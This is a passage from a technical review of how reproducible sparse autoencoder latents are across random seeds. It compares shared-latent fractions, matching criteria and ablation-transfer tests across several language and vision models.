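The small gap also limits how many duplicates the runs can contain, though less strictly. Suppose each run learns a fraction $q$ of its directions twice, chosen independently of the other run. When the first run has two copies of a direction and the other has one, a copy is left over. This happens for about $q(1-q)$ of the first run's directions, so a gap near 2% implies that $q$ is either very small or close to 1. Duplicates that appear in both runs cause no gap, so the comparison would miss them. Such duplicates would arise if, for example, adding a second latent for very common features always reduced the loss.

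A small gap also doesn't show that the dictionaries agree, since random dictionaries of this size have almost no gap either. Orphans in a wide SAE likewise add very little to the gap.

*Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) appears to contradict these results. It reports on SAEs trained on MNIST images of handwritten digits. In one set-up, 48% of latents had a closest match above 0.7 in another seed's decoder, but only 1.7% were shared by the double-matching test, which requires one-to-one partners and also compares encoders. The encoders seem to explain the low shared fraction. When Jedryszek and Crook added a penalty on the squared weights, the shared fraction rose to 12.5%, although the closest-match figure fell to 43%. They held the decoder columns at unit length, so the penalty could only act on the encoder.

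The gap on MNIST probably arises because pixels near the edge are black in almost every image. Unless a penalty shrinks them, the encoder weights for those pixels keep their random starting values because they receive hardly any training signal, and this lowers the cosine between seeds. The gap is therefore not evidence of widespread duplicates.

### A mean cosine of 0.80

Song and colleagues report more encouraging results for the same language model. They trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on the residual stream at layer 8 of Pythia-160M, using 500 million tokens and three seeds. TopK SAEs reached a PW-MCC of about 0.80, and BatchTopK SAEs did about as well. These are best-case scores, because Song and colleagues chose the settings for each design that gave the highest PW-MCC.

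A mean of 0.80 is consistent with a shared fraction of 42% because weak matches count partially toward the mean but not at all toward the shared fraction. For example, if three quarters of the latents matched at 0.95 and the rest at 0.35, the mean would be 0.80.

The SAEs themselves also differ. In the Pythia experiment by Paulo and Belrose, every shared latent belongs to the group in which the encoder and decoder matchings agree, so that group contains at least 42% of the latents. The average similarity is 0.72 inside the group and 0.33 outside it, so the overall mean must lie between 0.49 and 0.72. Those SAEs therefore agreed less than the ones that reached 0.80, even on a similar scale.

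We can also convert in the other direction. Song and colleagues sorted the matched pairs of two TopK SAEs by cosine and asked a language model to rate, from 1 to 10, how similar the explanations of the two latents were. They averaged the ratings over 20 pairs in each group:

| Decoder cosine | Matched pairs | Similarity of explanations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.07–0.11 | 34 | 1.71 |
| 0.11–0.19 | 311 | 2.19 |
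| 0.19–0.34 | 975 | 3.27 |
| 0.34–0.58 | 1,423 | 4.12 |
| 0.58–1.00 | 13,640 | 8.28 |

The top group holds 83% of the pairs, so at most 83% can have a cosine of 0.7 or more. Even if every pair in the other groups had the highest cosine its group allows, the top group would have to average at least 0.87 to bring the overall mean to 0.80, so at least 48% of all pairs must reach 0.7. The fraction comparable to 42% is therefore between 48% and 83%, before any encoder condition is applied. The GPT-2 average of 75%, also at 16,384 latents and without an encoder condition, falls within this range.

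Several differences could explain the remaining gap in scores. The higher-scoring SAEs had half as many latents, their settings were chosen to increase agreement, and their matches did not have to pass an encoder test. They were also trained on a different part of the model. However, their training used one sixteenth as many tokens, which should have lowered their score.

The ratings in the table show that a forced pair usually joins two unrelated latents. Explanations of pairs below 0.58 were rated as mostly different, and those in the top group as mostly alike. The ratings don't justify a cutoff of 0.7 in particular, because the top group combines pairs at 0.6 with pairs at 0.99. Two latents can also receive a high rating even if they fire on different tokens, because the rating compares only their short descriptions.

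Agreement was higher for latents that fired more often. The matched cosine averaged 0.51 for latents that fired fewer than about 2.4 times per million tokens and 0.96 for those that fired more than about 26,700 times. The results from GPT-2 are consistent with this. Paulo and Belrose report a less consistent pattern, in which the latents that fired most were shared with all eight other SAEs but many orphans fired more often than the average shared latent.

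The studies also disagree about which SAE design is most reproducible. Standard ReLU SAEs had a lower PW-MCC than TopK SAEs on Pythia, but both studies that counted individual latents found ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty more reproducible. Song and colleagues attribute the low score of their standard SAEs to many latents that rarely fired. On GPT-2, the training loss included a term that revives inactive latents, which may have prevented this problem. The ranking of designs probably depends as much on such details as on the activation function.

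### More data and smaller weights

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, asked how much data an SAE needs before its latents settle. They compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million activations with a reference trained on 500 million, and applied the double-matching test. For the language model Gemma-2-2B, the results were:

| SAE design | Training activations | Same partner in both matchings | Shared at 0.7 |
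|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% |
| BatchTopK | 25 million | 80.2% | 16.9% |
| BatchTopK | 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% |
| ReLU | 5 million | 76.2% | 28.4% |
| ReLU | 25 million | 83.1% | 41.1% |
| ReLU | 50 million | 85.3% | 47.3% |

By 25 million activations, reconstruction was already close to the reference's, so it would have been a poor guide to whether the dictionary had settled. The first row also shows why the double-matching test needs a cosine cutoff. Two thirds of the latents had the same partner in both matchings, but the mean decoder cosine was only 0.454. In one low-similarity pair, a latent for the word "average" was matched with one that responded to mathematical formatting.

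These figures are not comparable with those from different seeds, because the SAEs seem to have started from the same weights. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues show, the latent has the same index in both SAEs (2782 in one pair and 1507 in the other). Indices are arbitrary, so these matches would be very unlikely between independent runs. None of the five example pairs from the two Pythia seeds shares an index.

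The smallest run may also have stayed close to its starting point. With batches of 2,048 and each activation used once, 5 million activations allow about 2,400 updates, compared with 244,000 for the reference. However, the paper states that every budget had the same number of optimisation steps, which is incompatible with using each activation once. If the number of steps did differ, the table shows the effect of longer training as well as more data, and the high rate of identical partners may remain from a shared starting point.

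Their theorem gives conditions under which an SAE trained on a fixed fraction of the data converges to the same dictionary as one trained on all of it. Training must approach the lowest possible loss, and every solution with that loss must have the same directions, in any order. The experiments with different seeds suggest that at least one of these conditions fails in practice. More data alone would not make a failed condition hold, which is consistent with the plateau of unstable latents in GPT-2.

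A penalty on the weights can also narrow the choice of solutions. Jedryszek and Crook added one to TopK SAEs trained on Pythia-70M and compared three seeds. Among latents they classed as alive, the shared fraction rose from under 2% to about 35%. The baseline is far below the 42% on Pythia-160M, so the penalty may be correcting a weakness of this training recipe.

Most of the rise comes from a smaller denominator. At the sparsity level Jedryszek and Crook studied most closely, the penalty left 1,699 of 16,384 latents alive. Two percent of the full dictionary is about 330 latents, and 35% of the survivors is about 600. The number of shared latents may have only about doubled, while about 90% of the dictionary disappeared. Narrower SAEs also agree more without any penalty. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that much of the benefit comes from choosing a smaller dictionary, but they did not train one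 to check.

Another test used *steering*, which adds a latent's decoder direction to the model's activations while it generates text. A language model judged whether the text moved towards the concept in the latent's explanation. The success rate rose from 6.3% to 13.0% with the penalty. However, 115 of the 300 latents sampled from the penalised SAE had no valid explanation and were left out. Counting them as failures would lower the 13.0% to 8.0%. The test also compares two groups of latents from different SAEs, so it does not show whether a latent and its match in an SAE trained from another seed steer the model in the same way.

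Agreement is also low outside language models. In *PHYSSAE*, Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar (2026) trained SAEs with 512 latents on networks that solve physics equations. The mean cosine similarity between one-to-one matched latents from different seeds was 0.33–0.37, and only 1–2% of pairs exceeded 0.7. Random directions in these networks' 128 dimensions would score about 0.26. *PHYSSAE* argues that the latents' effects are stable even though their directions are not, but the evidence it cites compares different physics networks, not different SAEs on the same network.

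### Whether matched latents have the same effect

Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested the effects directly. The experiments used DINOv2 and SigLIP, two networks that turn images into lists of vectors, with five SAEs from different seeds in each setting. Li matched decoder columns with the Hungarian algorithm, then removed a latent's contribution from one layer and recorded the change $\delta$ in the network's output. Removing the latent's match in another SAE gave a second change $\delta'$. The pair passes if

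$$\frac{\sum \|\delta' - \delta\|^2}{\sum \|\delta\|^2} \le 0.25,$$

where the sums run over a set of images. A match that has the right effect at half the strength only just passes.

| Setting | Matched pairs | Encoder and decoder cosines above 0.7 | Pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6, 6,144 latents | 2,560 | 512 (20%) | 304 (12%) |
| SigLIP, layer 11, 6,144 latents | 2,560 | 1,338 (52%) | 1,057 (41%) |
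| DINOv2, layer 11, 3,072 latents | 2,560 | 2,016 (79%) | 1,790 (70%) |

The passes are not accidental, because none of the 3,200 pairs in each setting passed when the second SAE had random decoder directions, and no pair passed when Li shuffled the matches among trained latents. In all three settings, every pair that passed had both cosines above 0.7, but 41% of the pairs above 0.7 failed in the first setting, 21% in the second and 11% in the third.

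The geometry at the edited layer helps to explain these failures. Let $c$ be the decoder cosine, $\rho$ the cosine between the two latents' activations over all image positions, and $r$ the ratio of their overall strengths. The same error, measured on the contributions that the two latents make at that layer, is

$$1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho.$$

The best possible strength is $r = c\rho$, which leaves an error of $1 - (c\rho)^2$. With a decoder cosine of 0.7, the error is at least 0.51, even if the latents fire on exactly the same inputs. Reducing the error to 0.25 requires $c\rho$ of at least 0.87. A cutoff of 0.7 is therefore reasonable for recognising a counterpart but too low to assume that the counterpart will have the same effect.

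Li used a separate setting to fit cutoffs for predicting a pass, which were 0.96 for the decoder and 0.71 for the encoder. In the three settings in the table, this rule was wrong for 57 to 86 of the 2,560 pairs. Predicting a pass whenever the error at the edited layer was at most 0.25 reduced the mistakes to between 23 and 34. The improvement makes sense because decoder directions carry no information about when a latent fires. To check this, Li moved the encoder rows to different latents and left every decoder column in place. All the decoder cosines were exactly 1, but none of the 640 pairs passed.

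The same experiments test whether an orphan has been split or rotated in the other run. Li tried to reproduce each latent's contribution with a weighted sum of the contributions of all the latents in the second SAE. This raised the number of passes only slightly, from 304 to 345 in the first setting, from 1,057 to 1,104 in the second and from 1,790 to 1,852 in the third. Among the pairs without two high cosines, at most 11 passed in any setting. Two runs may span the same subspace, but their latents fire on different inputs, and fixed weights can't correct for that. In these image networks, at least, the latents of a new SAE usually can't reproduce the effect of a latent lost to a change of seed.
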